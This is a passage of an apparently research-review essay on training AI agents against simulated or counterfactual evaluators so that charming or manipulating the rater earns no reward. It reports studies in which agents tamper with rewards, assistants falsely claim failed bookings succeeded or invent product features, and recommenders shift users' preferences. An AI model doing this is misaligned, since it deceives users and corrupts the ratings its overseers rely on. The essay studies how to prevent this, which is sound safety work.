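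An evaluator's leniency resembles the hidden object, since a charmed evaluator and an uncharmed one may look the same until they give a score. A trainer using this method would need to label which imagined actions charmed the evaluator. Zhou and Zhang got their labels from the simulator's hidden state, which does not exist for a real person. They also state that their model does not learn a structural causal model, so it can predict what follows an action, but not what different actions would have led to under the same random conditions.

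That pairing needs explicit noise. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a conventional world model as giving a separate outcome distribution for each action, and a counterfactual one as giving the joint distribution of outcomes across all actions. The paper proves that the separate distributions do not determine the joint one, using a version of the coin example with a continuous quantity in place of heads and tails.

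The standard way to answer a counterfactual question is to infer the noise from what happened, change the action, and rerun the model with the same noise. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that two imagined runs may both look plausible yet differ in hidden background factors. Comparing them then measures the effect of those differences as well as the effect of the action. According to the paper, a counterfactual without a well-calibrated estimate of the noise is "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

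The first step, recovering the noise behind the original run, is easier when the world model generated that run itself. *Twin Rollouts* (2026), which works with video world models, stores all the random numbers behind an imagined run and reuses them with different actions, so the model has nothing to infer. The noise for each moment in the simulated world stays attached to that moment, which keeps the two runs aligned. For a recording of real events, the program must estimate the noise, and *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that several explanations may fit the same observations.

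*Look Back* (2026) uses a model that takes the actual outcome and a different action and predicts how the outcome would have changed, without modelling the noise distribution. The model can learn this from pairs of outcomes that share the same noise, which a simulator can supply but a human evaluator cannot. The alternative is to run a trained model backwards to recover the noise, but the result then depends on how that model uses its random numbers.

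A trainer who can store the noise from imagined runs should therefore run the whole training loop, including the default, inside the model. As with any simulator, the result is exact only for the simulated world.

### Letting people score imagined behaviour

When nobody can write down a reward function, an agent can learn one from people's judgments of simulated behaviour. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called ReQueST. It first trains a world model on recorded behaviour, then uses the model to generate short runs. A user labels each step of these runs as good, unsafe or neutral, and a set of neural networks learns to predict the labels. The agent then plans in the world model and scores its plans with the learned reward function.

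The program does not choose the runs at random. It searches for four types:

- runs on which the networks disagree most, because a label there is likely to teach them something;
- runs with the highest predicted reward, which expose behaviour that the networks wrongly rate as good;
- runs with the lowest predicted reward, which confirm what counts as unsafe; and
- runs unlike any labelled so far.

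Another setting controls how realistic the runs must be. Strictly realistic runs worked best in a car-racing game. A navigation task needed unrealistic ones because the agent would later start from a place it had never visited in training.

In the navigation task, the learned reward function recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. Agents trained on labels from real runs failed 75% of the time because they had not encountered the trap during training. The users in these experiments were programs that always gave the correct label.

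*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz et al., 2022) used human contractors for a task in which an agent had to eat three apples in a simulated arena. The contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the world model could learn how it worked. Two rounds of feedback took only another 10 hours. For each imagined video clip, a contractor drew a curve rating how good each moment was, from −1 to 1.

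One version of the arena tests reward tampering. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives a reward set by the distance between two red blocks, which agents can push. It pushed the blocks as far apart as it could. This kept its reward permanently high and hid any reward from eating apples, so it barely did the task. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task.

This is the closest experiment to a counterfactual reward in a learned world model, but it combines two safeguards and does not show how much each contributed. The ReQueST agent's reward came from the learned function, so the agent could not raise it by moving the blocks as the ordinary agent did. The contractors also gave low scores for going near the blocks. Rahtz and colleagues consider this penalty necessary because the blocks stood on the way to the apples, and an agent indifferent to the blocks would have bumped into them.

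ReQueST fixes the evaluator's state at the time of labelling and plans with the current reward function, so nothing the agent does after deployment can change the scores it plans with. Influence is still possible in two ways. First, the learned function scores predicted images, so a plan that spoils the camera's view could score well. Second, evaluators watch clips that a program has selected for high predicted approval. As the function gets better at predicting approval, this search may find clips that mislead people as well as clips that show good behaviour.

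Both papers rely on people to catch such cases. Rahtz and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that people can do this for current tasks, but say the assumption may be too strong for future systems, which might tamper in ways people cannot recognise. In the assistant example, an imagined flattering note may flatter the evaluator who reads it, and the label will then include the effect the trainer wanted to remove.

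## How can a human or automated evaluator be simulated?

A program can replace the person who reads the flattering note, but if flattery raises that person's scores, it will also raise the scores from an accurate model of that person. An agent trained on the model's scores would then learn to flatter.

### Two kinds of simulated evaluator

A reactive copy predicts the score the person would give after everything the agent has done, including its attempts to charm them. It estimates the observed reward, R(S(a), Z(a)). An uninfluenced copy predicts the score the person would give the same work if their own state were what it would have been under the default action. It estimates R(S(a), Z(ā)), the reward that a path-specific objective needs. In the running example, both copies give Research 7.5 points, but the reactive copy gives Charm 8.5 and the uninfluenced copy gives it 4.5.

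A trainer can build an uninfluenced copy of the evaluator from a reactive one if a program can save and overwrite the reactive copy's state. The uninfluenced copy then takes the simulator's place in the training loop. Reactive copies can also predict how the evaluator would change under a default policy and let the trainer measure how much a finished agent influences people. If the trainer uses a reactive copy's score directly as the reward, however, the incentive to manipulate returns.

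Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a "reward model" learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If some of the rated answers charmed the raters, the reward model has learned to predict the ratings of charmed people. It is then a reactive copy of the raters, which is easy to overlook because no person takes part when the language model is trained on its scores.

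### Learning how people change from what they choose

In the news experiment, Farquhar and colleagues could read the rule for how users' interests change from the simulation's code. For real people, researchers can either borrow a model of changing opinions from a field such as psychology or learn one from data, as *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) explains. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) takes the second approach.

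In one simulated setting, a recommender repeatedly shows a user a selection of items, called a slate, and the user picks one item. Preferences and items are points on a circle. An item's engagement value is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, so it is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the exact opposite. The recommender observes the slates and the user's choices, but not the user's preferences.

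A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, reads a user's past slates and choices and estimates the user's next preferences as a probability distribution. An assumed choice model then turns those preferences into a prediction of what the user will pick:

P(x | s, u) ∝ P(s = x) × exp(β x·u)

x is an item, s is the slate, u is the user's preference, and x·u is the engagement value. Users are more likely to pick items that are common in the slate and close to their preference, and β sets how consistently they do so. Training adjusts the network until its predicted choices match the recorded ones, without observing users' preferences.

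The network needs the assumed formula because a user who picks sport two times in three might prefer it slightly and choose carefully, or prefer it strongly and choose carelessly. Carroll and colleagues tested a choice model with wrong values of β and found that the estimates stayed close to those of exact inference with the true dynamics, though larger errors in β made them worse. The error in predicting choices was a good indicator of how wrong the formula was, and a real platform can measure this error. A model of an evaluator would need a similar formula connecting the evaluator's state to the score, such as "10 times quality, plus 5 if lenient".

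The training data came from 10,000 simulated users, each run for 10 steps. The users' true preferences, which the network had to infer, started near 130° on the circle and drifted towards preferences the users expected to be easier to satisfy. Users with preferences around 80° choose somewhat more consistently, and those around 270° much more consistently. Consistent users are easier to engage, so a recommender gains by shifting users' preferences towards these angles. Carroll and colleagues designed the environment so that manipulation would be rewarded.

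### Natural preferences and the penalty

Judging whether a recommender has changed people too much requires knowing how they would have changed without it. Ideally, one would simulate users who could see and fully consider all the available content. Nobody can collect data on such users, so Carroll and colleagues define "natural" preferences as those a user would have after seeing slates from a random recommender. This is the policy baseline, with random recommendations as the default.

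One network estimates a user's starting preferences from their later choices, and another simulates the user forwards from there under the random recommender. In half of the runs, the recommender showed a slate representing the whole pool of content 80% of the time, so the log contained plenty of behaviour close to the default. A trainer modelling an evaluator would also want a log in which the default, or something like it, occurs often.

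For each item the user picks, the recommender's reward is a weighted sum of the engagement value under the user's real preferences at that moment, their starting preferences, and their natural preferences. The last two terms come from a penalty. Carroll and colleagues measure how far a recommender has moved someone by the gap between engagement under real preferences and engagement under the starting or natural ones, and they subtract these gaps from ordinary engagement. In the experiments, the three terms have equal weights.

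The table covers recommenders trained to maximise long-run reward, either on the true user dynamics or in the learned simulator. It gives the true engagement summed over a run and the learned model's estimate of that total.

| Trained on | Penalty | Real preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences | True total | Learned model's estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | No | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
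| True dynamics | Yes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Learned simulator | No | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Learned simulator | Yes | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Without the penalty, the recommenders kept people engaged with items that their earlier selves would on balance have disliked. The penalised recommenders got somewhat less engagement but did far better on the total, as expected, since the penalty trains them to maximise it. More informatively, a policy trained in the learned simulator scored 15.52, almost as much as the 16.05 of one trained on the true dynamics.

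The learned model scored the recommenders that manipulated users much too highly. It gave the unpenalised recommender trained in the simulator a total of 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. Most of that error is in the natural-preferences term, which the model estimated at 1.48 instead of −1.83. For the other unpenalised recommender, it estimated this term at 2.05 instead of −1.09. For the penalised recommenders, its estimates of the term were off by at most 0.7. So the counterfactual estimates were worst where the recommender had changed people most, although the model still ranked both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones.

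One possible cause is that the published pseudo-code infers a user's starting preferences from choices made under the policy being trained. Exact inference would be right on average whatever the policy showed the user, but a learned model may infer that the user started with a taste the recommender created. The policy could then influence the preferences imputed to the user, which would break the rule that imputed values must not depend on the action.

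### The part of the incentive that remains

The penalty discourages influencing users, but the objective still rewards it through its first term, which uses real preferences. A recommender that moves someone towards 270° still scores higher on that term, and it will do so whenever the gain exceeds the loss on the other two terms. A path-specific objective would drop the first term.

Dropping it would still leave the gap in the example of Charlie and his water, because the program scores items picked by the real, influenced user. Carroll and colleagues note that a system scored only against starting preferences would try to keep people from changing. It would do this because people whose preferences stay the same keep picking items that suit their starting preferences.

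### Language models as simulated users

A language model can play the user without a formula for choices, since it can read a conversation and reply or rate it as a person might. Williams and Carroll did this in 2024, using a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to rate the assistant's messages in most of their tasks. Training pushed the assistant towards conversations with especially high ratings and away from those with especially low ones, and the cycle repeated with the updated assistant.

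In one task, the user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. On public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training.

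These simulated users are reactive copies, and training directly on their ratings rewarded the agent for whatever produced a good rating. The experiments used fairly small models and no real people. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real users were less sycophantic than the models, which is one reason to be cautious about the details. This finding doesn't undermine the basic point that an agent will exploit a rater who can be exploited.

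*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that flattery in language models arises mainly while a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers, and that training on people's preferences plays a secondary role. A path-specific objective does not favor one equally rewarded action over another, so a model that already flatters before reinforcement learning begins may continue to do so. If the same model also supplies the default action, the simulated evaluator will have been flattered in the default run too.

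### Showing the evaluator how things turned out

In the booking task, the user gives a good rating because they believe something false. Resetting them to their state before the conversation would not help, because they would read the same false statement and give their rating without knowing the outcome.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore delays the rating until after a simulated outcome. Its main setting is a shop where a chatbot can see the features of three products and the customer cannot. The customer asks questions, then buys one of the products or none. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the chatbot at this point. In RLHS, a world model first simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding that the television lacks the resolution they needed, and then the customer rates the chatbot. During training, a larger language model played both the customer and the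 world model.

The benefit to the customer is 0 if they buy nothing, −1 if the product they buy lacks what they needed, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while this benefit fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim features that the products did not have. With simulated outcomes, satisfaction and benefit both rose.

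Liang and colleagues then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people, who rated them from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Benefit to the customer | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

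The first column shows why a trainer who collects only immediate ratings would not notice the problem. People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought.

The method needs a world model, but not an especially accurate one. If the program leaves the conversation out of the world model's prompt, the chatbot cannot affect the model's errors about how the product performs. This is the same reasoning as for an imputed evaluator state, applied to one part of that state, the evaluator's expectation of the outcome. The chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, as it should, since its job is to give good advice.

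Two other ways of influencing the rating remain. First, the evaluator still takes the conversation into account, so a charming chatbot may get a better rating for the same outcome. In the running example, the evaluator would learn how useful the report proved to be but would still be lenient. To prevent this, a trainer could show the outcome to an evaluator who had not read the conversation. Second, people in the human study who bought nothing received no further information. A chatbot trained under that rule could talk a customer out of a good purchase without being found out, much as the booking assistant learned to do. Liang and colleagues also simulated a version in which the evaluator sees the complete information, which would prevent this.

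### Imputing the state of a language model

When the evaluator is a language model, a program can directly overwrite its state, which consists of its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads text.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, gave a model multiple-choice questions in two forms, a clean one and one in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They recorded the activations from the clean prompt and copied them over those from the other prompt wherever the two texts matched. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, then resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting only one layer raised this to just 65%. Copying activations in this way is literally imputation, and the gap between the two results suggests that the suggestion's influence is not confined to one layer.

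Irpan and colleagues also trained models to do this unaided. One method teaches the model to answer the suggestive prompt as it would have answered the clean one. The other teaches it to reproduce its activations on the clean prompt. Both reduced sycophancy in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models in these experiments answered questions, as a judge does when asked how good a piece of work is. For a judge, the clean prompt would be the one without the agent's charm.

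Consistency training tends to teach a model to ignore cues, including helpful ones. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of it on two small models. When a user suggested the correct answer to a question the model would otherwise get wrong, training reduced the suggestion's influence about as much as it did for wrong suggestions. All the training prompts placed the suggestion before the question, and for two of the four versions, moving it to the end of the prompt removed almost all of the benefit. A judge trained this way might therefore ignore an honest explanation but still be swayed by flattery at the end of a prompt.

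Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, aim to block the influence of pressure but not of evidence. In their test, a model sees several pieces of evidence about a hidden fact and commits to an answer. A user then disagrees, and the prompt states how reliable that user is. The disagreement is evidence the model should take into account if the user is reliable, and only pressure if not. Because the designers set all the probabilities, they can calculate the right response exactly.

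When the model answers, the program runs it a second time on a version of the prompt that keeps the evidence but removes the pressure. It then copies the activations of a few late layers from this reference run into the real one. The table compares this method with other approaches on a model with 7 billion parameters. The first number is how often the model kept its answer under pressure alone, and the second is how often it changed its answer when the evidence justified it.

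| Method | Resists pressure | Responds to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning only to resist pressure | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Copying from a reference run | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A trained module that needs no reference run | 0.73 | 0.97 |

Fine-tuning produced a model that almost never changed its answer. The reference run did better because the person who writes its prompt chooses which influences to keep, the same choice a designer makes when dividing the world into delicate and robust state. Yang and Yeung present the perfect score as an upper limit that applies when someone can write such a prompt. Copying whole layers largely copies over the reference answer, so the result mostly confirms that the reference was good.

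The method also worked on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where it reduced the rate at which three models gave in to insistent users from between 58% and 90% to zero. When the program copied activations from the reference run of an unrelated question, the models resisted only about a third of the time, so the content of the reference mattered.

### Asking a judge for the uninfluenced verdict

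A language model judge is easier to simulate than a person. If it has no memory and is not retrained on its past verdicts, the agent can influence it only through its prompt. Z is then everything in the prompt except the work being judged, and a program can impute Z by assembling the prompt.

1. Start with the instructions, the description of the person being simulated and any earlier conversation, all as they would have been after the default action.
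2. Add the work, such as the report or the changed files. A program should copy it from where the agent left it, so that the agent has no chance to introduce it.
3. Add facts about how well the work performs from sources that the agent cannot write to, such as test results or a simulated outcome.
4. Ask the same question for every candidate action, several times, and average the answers.
5. Train on that average.

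The trainer can also restore the agent's messages and have the judge score again. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the agent gained by influencing the judge. This estimate is useful for monitoring, but it should not be part of the reward, because it would then penalize every kind of influence.

In the first two steps, the judge should not see the agent's messages to the evaluator, the agent's account of its own work, or the real evaluator's comments and scores, which the agent may already have influenced. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that language-model judges accepted more failed runs when the agent's written reasoning was changed but its actions were not, and that warning the judges only partly helped. Leaving this text out is therefore safer than asking a judge to ignore it.

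Withholding an agent's explanation from the judge may remove the quickest way to understand difficult work. If the user needs the explanation, it belongs in the report, where the judge will see it. Otherwise, a program can verify the checkable claims in it, such as "all the tests pass", and then pass them on to the judge.

Withholding information stops the agent from influencing a judge, but the judge may still be wrong. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges tend to pass runs that read well but failed. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues automatically rewrote a judge's grading instructions until its verdicts agreed better with known outcomes. On new tasks from a customer-service benchmark, the share of failed runs that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. This is weak evidence because the difference amounts to three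 runs, but the approach makes sense for a simulated evaluator. A trainer could use cases with known outcomes to correct the judge before any agent trains against it.

### When the work and the persuasion are the same text

The simulation is straightforward if the charm is in a separate note. Yang and Yeung could remove the pressure from their prompts because it was a separate piece of text, and they expect trouble when pressure and evidence are in the same passage. The reference would then remove too much or too little, and the method can be no better than its reference.

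Suppose the assistant puts its charm into the wording of the report itself, in a way that works on any reader. Resetting the evaluator to their state after Plain no longer helps, because they become lenient while reading the report. Charm scores 8.5 again, and the agent learns to choose it.

The trainer could have another model rewrite each report in a neutral style before the judge reads it. If the rewriting removes a fraction f of the charm's effect, the chance of a lenient judge is 0.9 − 0.8f, and Charm scores 4 + 5 × (0.9 − 0.8f). This falls below Research's 7.5 once f exceeds a quarter. But an assistant that does the research and also writes charmingly scores 7 + 5 × (0.9 − 0.8f), which is more than honest research scores for any f below 1. If f is a half, it scores 9.5. Imperfect rewriting can therefore make Research score higher than Charm, but training will still favour whatever charm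 survives the rewriting. The rewriting may also damage the report, since clear and well-ordered writing is part of its quality.

Another option is to ask the judge narrower questions. A judge has less room to be lenient when asked whether a report gives a source for each figure than when asked how good the report is. But the score then covers only what the questions cover, so the agent has a reason to neglect everything else. Simulating outcomes avoids this problem when someone can check whether the work achieves its purpose. If the report recommends a supplier, the program can simulate what happens to a firm that follows the advice, and the score need not depend on anyone's opinion of the prose.

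Some work has no outcome apart from its effect on its audience. A lesson is meant to change what a pupil believes, and a speech to persuade. An evaluator who remained in the default state would have learned nothing from the lesson and would rate it worthless. The score is then determined by what the designer chooses to treat as delicate, which no simulator can decide.

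## Which model errors bring the incentive back?

Even after a designer has decided what counts as delicate, the trainer has to predict an evaluator that nobody will ever observe, and some of the predictions will be wrong. Many of these errors are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even if the imputed Z is inaccurate, an agent that is optimal for the objective has no control incentive over Z in the modified graph, provided that the imputed value does not depend on the action. The proof uses only the arrows of the graph, so it doesn't require the imputed values to be accurate. A trainer could toss a coin to decide whether the imputed evaluator is lenient, and the agent would still gain nothing by making the real one more lenient.

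The guarantee does not cover side effects, which fall under what Carey calls an "impact incentive", a tendency to influence a variable whether or not doing so helps earn reward. It also applies only to the graph that the trainer's program actually implements. Farquhar and colleagues note that when the agent cannot see the whole state, the modified graph must block paths to both the hidden and visible parts of Z. For example, a program leaves a path open if it resets the evaluator's recorded mood but lets the agent affect their memory of earlier conversations.

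### An error that is the same for every action

Suppose the simulator predicts that the evaluator would be lenient after Plain with probability q, when the true probability is 0.1. If the trainer uses q to score every action, Plain scores 4 + 5q, Research 7 + 5q and Charm 4 + 5q. Research scores 3 points more than the other two, whatever q is.

That result depends on leniency adding the same 5 points to every report. If a lenient evaluator instead gives every report a 9, Research scores 7(1 − q) + 9q and Charm scores 4(1 − q) + 9q, so the gap is 3(1 − q). The gap is 2.7 at the true q of 0.1, but 0.3 if the simulator uses q = 0.9. Charm still gains nothing over Plain, so the incentive to influence the evaluator has not come back. But the agent has much less incentive to do good work, because the simulated evaluator rarely responds to quality. If Research also lost 1 point, say for extra computing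 time, the agent would stop choosing it once q passed two thirds. Even without that penalty, the trainer would need 81 times as many runs to tell Research from Charm at q = 0.9 as at q = 0.1, since the gap is nine times smaller and the scores are just as noisy.

A default policy that flatters the evaluator causes this problem even in a perfect simulator, because q really is high in that case, which is a practical reason to pick a default under which the evaluator judges carefully.

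### An imputed evaluator that depends on the action

A leak occurs when the imputed evaluator state depends on the action being scored. If a fraction k of Charm's real effect leaks into the imputed state, the imputed chance of leniency after Charm is 0.1 + 0.8k. Charm then scores 4.5 + 4k, which exceeds Research's 7.5 when k is above 0.75.

That threshold understates the method's risk because it assumes the assistant must choose between Research and Charm. An assistant that can do the research and also charm the evaluator scores 7.5 + 4k, which beats honest research for any k above zero. The threshold also falls if the evaluator's leniency lasts. If the assistant writes n reports for the same evaluator and charms the evaluator only during the first, it loses 3 points once and gains 4k on every report. Charm then scores higher in total than honest research when k exceeds 0.75/n, which is 0.075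 for ten reports.

A leak can come from the standard way of answering counterfactual questions, which infers the hidden noise from what actually happened, because what happened depends on the action taken. If the model is right, this dependence averages out. An evaluator who was lenient after Charm must have rolled 1 to 9, so the chance that they would also have been lenient after Plain is 1/9. Evaluators are lenient in nine in ten Charm runs, so the overall chance of leniency after Plain is 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, which is correct.

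Now suppose the model predicts Plain's results correctly but underestimates how often Charm works, predicting success only on rolls 1 to 5. Leniency after Charm then implies a roll from 1 to 5, so the inferred chance of leniency after Plain is 1/5. Charm actually works nine times in ten, so the imputed leniency averages 0.9 × 1/5 = 0.18.

| Predicted chance that Charm works | Imputed leniency after Charm | Score for Charm | Score for Research and Charm together |
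|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.10 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 6.25 | 9.25 |
| 0.1 (no effect) | 0.90 | 8.5 | 11.5 |

The model counts the extra leniency as something the evaluator already had. Charm alone gives a higher reward than Research only if the predicted chance is below about 0.13, but adding charm to research raises the reward whenever the model underrates Charm at all. This applies to an agent that discovers a new way to charm people, because the model's data contain no examples of it. The training loop described earlier avoids the problem by running the default forwards from a state saved before the action, so nothing that happened after the action enters the calculation.

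### An error about the report

A trainer can impute the evaluator perfectly and still teach the agent to use Charm. If the simulator overestimates the quality of the report after Charm by more than 0.3, it predicts a quality above 0.7 and a score above 7.5, so the agent picks Charm. By the path criterion, the agent has no incentive to control the evaluator, since it uses Charm because the simulator wrongly predicts a good report. Charm still influences the real evaluator as much as it would if the agent had that incentive.

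This error is easy to make because the trainer often has to infer quality from scores. Suppose the trainer assumes that leniency adds b points, when it really adds 5. Charm runs average 8.5 points with a lenient evaluator nine times in ten, so the trainer attributes 8.5 − 0.9b points to the report. Adding 0.1b for an uninfluenced evaluator gives 8.5 − 0.8b. Research scores 7.5 for any b, so the agent learns Charm if b is below 1.25. A trainer who does not record leniency in effect sets b to 0, and Charm then leads by 1 point, as in ordinary training. An assistant that combines research with charm scores 11.5 − 0.8b, which beats 7.5 for any b below the true value of 5.

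### Slightly wrong models of people

The value of b is part of a model of how people give scores, and no such model is perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much harm a small error in such a model can do when a program infers what people want from how they act. These programs usually model people as noisily rational, meaning that people choose better actions more often, and search for the reward that makes the recorded actions most likely.

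The first result is that even a tiny error in the assumed model of people can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as one likes in every situation, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, yet the squared error in their inferred reward is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The construction gives this person an unusual tendency at exactly the recorded actions. In one example, the person's probability density is a billion times higher in a tiny window around the single recorded action, but only if the reward has a particular extreme value.

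Hong and colleagues regard such people as contrived, and I think they are right about data that nobody has tampered with. Their second result rules them out by assuming that the probability of each action is a smooth, strongly log-concave function of the reward. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further will never make them switch back. Under this assumption, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most

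(2/c) × (average divergence between the true person and the assumed model)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, so a better model of people gives a smaller bound on the error. The constant c is larger when people's actions depend more sharply on the reward.

Their experiments fit this result. In small grid worlds where 30% of moves go astray, simulated people either underestimated that risk or cared too little about later rewards. The error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the error in the assumed model of the person. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The program's estimate of the pad's position improved as Hong and colleagues moved the assumed model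 from an expert player towards these players. The "true" player in that test was a program trained to imitate the ten people, so the test could not reveal errors in the imitation.

Assuming the wrong type of human error can do more damage than the error itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares programs that know how a simulated person is irrational with programs that always assume noisy rationality. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more damage than the differences between types of irrationality. For example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead may walk to a small reward nearby because they cannot see a larger one further off. A program that assumes they saw both will conclude that the larger one is worth little to them. Similarly, if a grader reads only the summary of a report, a trainer who assumes the grader read all of it will conclude that the rest doesn't matter.

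These results are less reassuring when an agent trains against the model. The bound averages the divergence over situations that people reach when acting for themselves, but an agent may steer towards situations where the model is least accurate. Hong and colleagues measure error in the reward rather than in the resulting behaviour, because in some environments small differences between two rewards lead to large differences in behaviour. Everitt and colleagues add that a model of noisily rational people does not describe feedback the agent has corrupted, which need not look rational.

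### The wrong pairing of report and evaluator

A simulator can predict each action's results perfectly and still be wrong about which results occur together. This is harmless in the running example, because the score is a sum, but it matters if a lenient evaluator gives every report a 9. The default evaluator is lenient half the time. Suppose half of all topics are hard. After Charm, the report is worth 0 on a hard topic and 8 on an easy one, so its average is still 4, while Research always yields 7.

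| When the default evaluator is lenient | Score for Charm | Score for Research |
|---|---|---|
| On the hard topics | 8.5 | 8 |
| Independently of difficulty | 6.5 | 8 |
| On the easy topics | 4.5 | 8 |

The agent learns Charm if the simulator pairs leniency with hard topics when either of the other two cases is true. This happens without a leak, because the default evaluator is lenient equally often whichever action the trainer scores. As in the coin example, no run can show which case is true unless the log records difficulty.

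Lally and colleagues call this causal uncertainty. More runs reduce the statistical uncertainty about each transition probability, but not this kind.

The two conditions that Lally and colleagues use to tighten their bounds, counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity, also have no effect when the two actions never lead to the same next state. This is a problem for detailed simulations of text, where the report after Charm will almost never match the report after Plain word for word. Describing reports only as "good" or "weak" would create some overlap, but the bounds would then depend on the designer's categories.

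The damage is smaller if the default evaluator is rarely lenient. If its leniency is 0.1 and no report is worth more than 9 on its merits, leniency adds between 0 and 0.9 points to any average score, however the simulator pairs reports with evaluators. Research then scores at least 7 and Charm at most 4.9.

### Data that the agent has shaped

Trainers often refit a simulator to new runs as the agent improves, so the agent's behaviour influences the simulator. If the agent has been charming its evaluators and the trainer estimates default leniency from those runs, the estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Within the next round of training, this error is the same for every action, so it obscures differences in quality but does not reward charm.

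Across rounds, however, it is a leak. Charming throughout one round earns 3 fewer points per report than research, but it raises every score in the next round by 5 × 0.8 = 4 points. An agent whose training credits it for later rounds would gain from this. Scoring each decision only within its own simulated task removes that credit, but a developer who keeps the agents with the best scores over several rounds may bring it back, as in the selection experiments of Krueger and colleagues.

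If an agent plans with a learned model and its reward function takes the model's estimate of the world as input, the agent may also have a reason to control how the model changes. Retraining may change how the model encodes the same belief, for example from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that plans for such changes could preserve the model or make sure that any change to it comes with a matching change to the reward function.

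The agent has no incentive to influence its future models if it ignores changes to them when planning, the reward function is fixed, and the model is private.

The same reasoning applies to a simulated evaluator. If the simulator overrates reports written after Charm, an agent that plans for the next refit has a reason to avoid runs that would expose the error. Privacy could fail too, if developers also use the simulator to decide whether to release the agent. The simulator then affects the world by another route, and the agent may gain by shaping it even if its plans ignore refits.

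### How much inaccuracy costs

For errors that do not fit neatly into one of these cases, there is a general bound on the loss. Write J(π) for the true path-specific objective of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for the simulated one. Suppose the two differ by at most e for every policy that training could reach. Let π* be the best of these policies by the true objective and π̂ the one that training selects because it is the best in simulation. Then

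J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first and last brackets are at most e each, and the middle one is at most 0 because π̂ has the highest simulated score. The selected policy therefore loses at most 2e. Lobel and Parr (2024) give this argument for ordinary rewards in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. In the running example, Research leads Charm by 3 points, so a simulator that is within 1.5 points on every action never gives Charm the higher score.

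The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, supplies a value for e from errors at single steps. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in a predicted reward, and ε_T the largest error in predicting the next state, measured as the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities. For a task of H steps,

e ≤ ε_R H + ε_T H(H − 1)/4

When a reward t steps ahead counts for only γ^t of its value, with γ below 1, the bound becomes

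e ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ ε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

Errors in predicting the next state matter more than errors in predicting rewards because they accumulate. A simulated run that makes an early mistake about the state can be wrong at every later step, so this part of the bound grows with the square of the task's length. If rewards are off by 0.01 and the simulator puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states, then ε_T is 0.02. Over 20 steps, the bound is 0.2 + 1.9 = 2.1 points out of a possible 20. Over 200 steps, it is 201 points, which exceeds the possible 200 and so gives no information.

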